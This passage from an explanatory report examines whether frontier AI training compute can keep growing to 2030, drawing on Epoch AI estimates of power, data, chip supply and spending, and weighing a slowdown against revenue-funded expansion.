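Epoch AI's power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much per watt by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also expected American data centres to have 30 gigawatts available for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, which gives 8 gigawatts.

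For data, it estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times as many as the largest training sets of 2024. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer training on all of that text would also make the model 30 times larger, so compute would rise 900-fold, to about 8×10^28 FLOP. Reaching 2×10^29 FLOP would require adding images, video or text generated by other models to the training data.

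Epoch AI's later work mostly supports the conclusion. *AI in 2030* (2025) found that growth in compute, data, investment and energy could continue to the end of the decade. Epoch AI thought the most likely causes of a change were investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes another Epoch AI paper, from April 2025, which extended the trend in the largest computing clusters. If the trend holds, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Reaching 9 gigawatts from Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would take growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

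A later finding makes the 2024 estimate look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* found that training, experiments and serving each use about a third of AI's power. If the largest company gave only a third of its power to one run, the run would have 3.3 gigawatts, about half of the 6 it needs. The company could divert the rest from experiments and customers for some months, but its research would slow and its revenue would fall.

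Chip supply has grown faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI estimated that the 2030 run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could get a fifth of world output, that output would have to reach about 100 million. Epoch AI expected the number of chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, sales will pass 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

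Yet the largest training runs have fallen behind the trend. From GPT-6 Astra's level, they would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. None of the four limits explains the slowdown. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 300,000 H100s could complete the Astra run in about three months, and OpenAI already had nearly six times that capacity at the end of 2025. The study tested what developers could build and left open whether they would want to build it, and so far they seem to have preferred other uses for their chips.

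### The leading developers' share of world compute

The leading developers' total compute has grown much faster than their largest training runs, partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled that year. In May 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that a developer's capacity cannot keep growing faster than the world's stock, because no developer can use more chips than exist.

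Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's running compute, and their use grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five. Growth in the total has since slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the two companies' share would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 80% by early 2029. The remaining compute would run out even sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX expanded at the same speed.

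Their plans for the next year or so fit this. OpenAI expected its compute to cost $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Its internal forecast of at least about 10 gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster than that as chips become more efficient. Outside analysts expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

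Once the leaders hold most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as chip makers and builders expand the total. The spending this takes follows from

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar

Epoch AI takes AI chips to be about 30% more cost-effective each year. Fourfold growth then requires spending to rise by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or 3.1, every year. Epoch AI describes the requirement as "more than doubling", which understates it, because doubling would buy only 2.6 times as much compute. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the totals are:

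| Year | Fourfold growth | 2.5-fold growth | Spending that only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 2029 | $9.5 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | $7.1 trillion | $8 trillion |

The $29 trillion is about a quarter of the world's current annual economic output. At $50 billion a gigawatt, it would pay for about 580 gigawatts of data centres in a single year, nearly half the generating capacity of the United States. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, Epoch AI's higher estimate, the 2030 figure falls to $19 trillion, which hardly changes the conclusion.

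Computing power would still grow if spending slowed. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips improved by 30% a year, sales would rise from roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 39, 51, 66 and 86 million in the years 2027 to 2030. The world would have about 290 million by the end of 2030, nearly six times as many as now. Even this growth would need around 80 gigawatts of new capacity, well over the 30 gigawatts possible under the IEA's projection.

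### Whether growth slows or revenue pays for it

Some forecasters conclude that growth in training compute must slow within a few years. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so another increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. If AI still can't do the most demanding work when the slowdown begins, getting there might take decades.

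Financial evidence gives this view some support. Bashir and colleagues cite projections that the five largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach 45% to 57% of their revenue in 2026, a level once seen only in utilities. The IEA finds that the companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds alone, so construction could slow quickly if lenders and shareholders became less willing to invest. Bank of America's forecast implies that spending will grow about 45% a year to 2028. If chips also improve by 30% a year, purchases of compute would grow 1.9-fold a year.

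The prediction that it will take decades is much less secure, because it makes little allowance for better methods. If these brought a sixfold gain each year, in about four years they would have the same effect as using 1,000 times the training compute.

The opposing view is that AI will earn enough to pay for its own expansion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues simulated a frontier model serving coding agents on GB300 chips. They estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt at API prices, while renting the chips would cost about $12 billion. At that rate, a company could recover $50 billion of building costs in six months.

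Actual revenue is far lower. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $68 billion a year. It probably had 3 to 5.5 gigawatts, so it earned roughly $12 to $23 billion a year per gigawatt. Much of its compute goes to research, and subscribers often pay less than API prices. A simulation also leaves out the time chips sit idle for lack of customers. SemiAnalysis, which published the estimate, sells its models to investors in these companies. The estimate is better evidence that serving is profitable at today's prices than that customers would buy ten times as much at those prices.

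If each gigawatt did earn $100 billion a year, and kept earning it as capacity grew, the fourfold path would have about 300 gigawatts in use by 2030, earning some $30 trillion a year. That would just cover the $29 trillion of new building, but customers would be paying the equivalent of a quarter of today's world output for AI. They could afford that only if AI had made the economy much larger by then. Epoch AI therefore expects fourfold growth to continue only with an economic transformation.

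The two views imply different outcomes by about 2028. If growth is slowing, the leading developers' compute will grow about twofold a year or less, chip rents will fall as memory and packaging catch up, and models will improve mostly through better methods. Roles that need a lot of inference will then spread as fast as chips get cheaper. If revenue is paying for fourfold growth, spending will pass $3 trillion in 2028, AI revenue will roughly triple each year, and national accounts will show much faster economic growth.

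Bank of America's forecast of $2.1 trillion for 2028 is well below what fourfold growth would cost and slightly above what 2.5-fold growth would cost. Fourfold growth would also need about 60 gigawatts of new data centres that year. Because grid connections and turbines take years to obtain, suppliers would already have to be committing most of that power. The 93 large sites that Morales counts total only 50 gigawatts across all future years.
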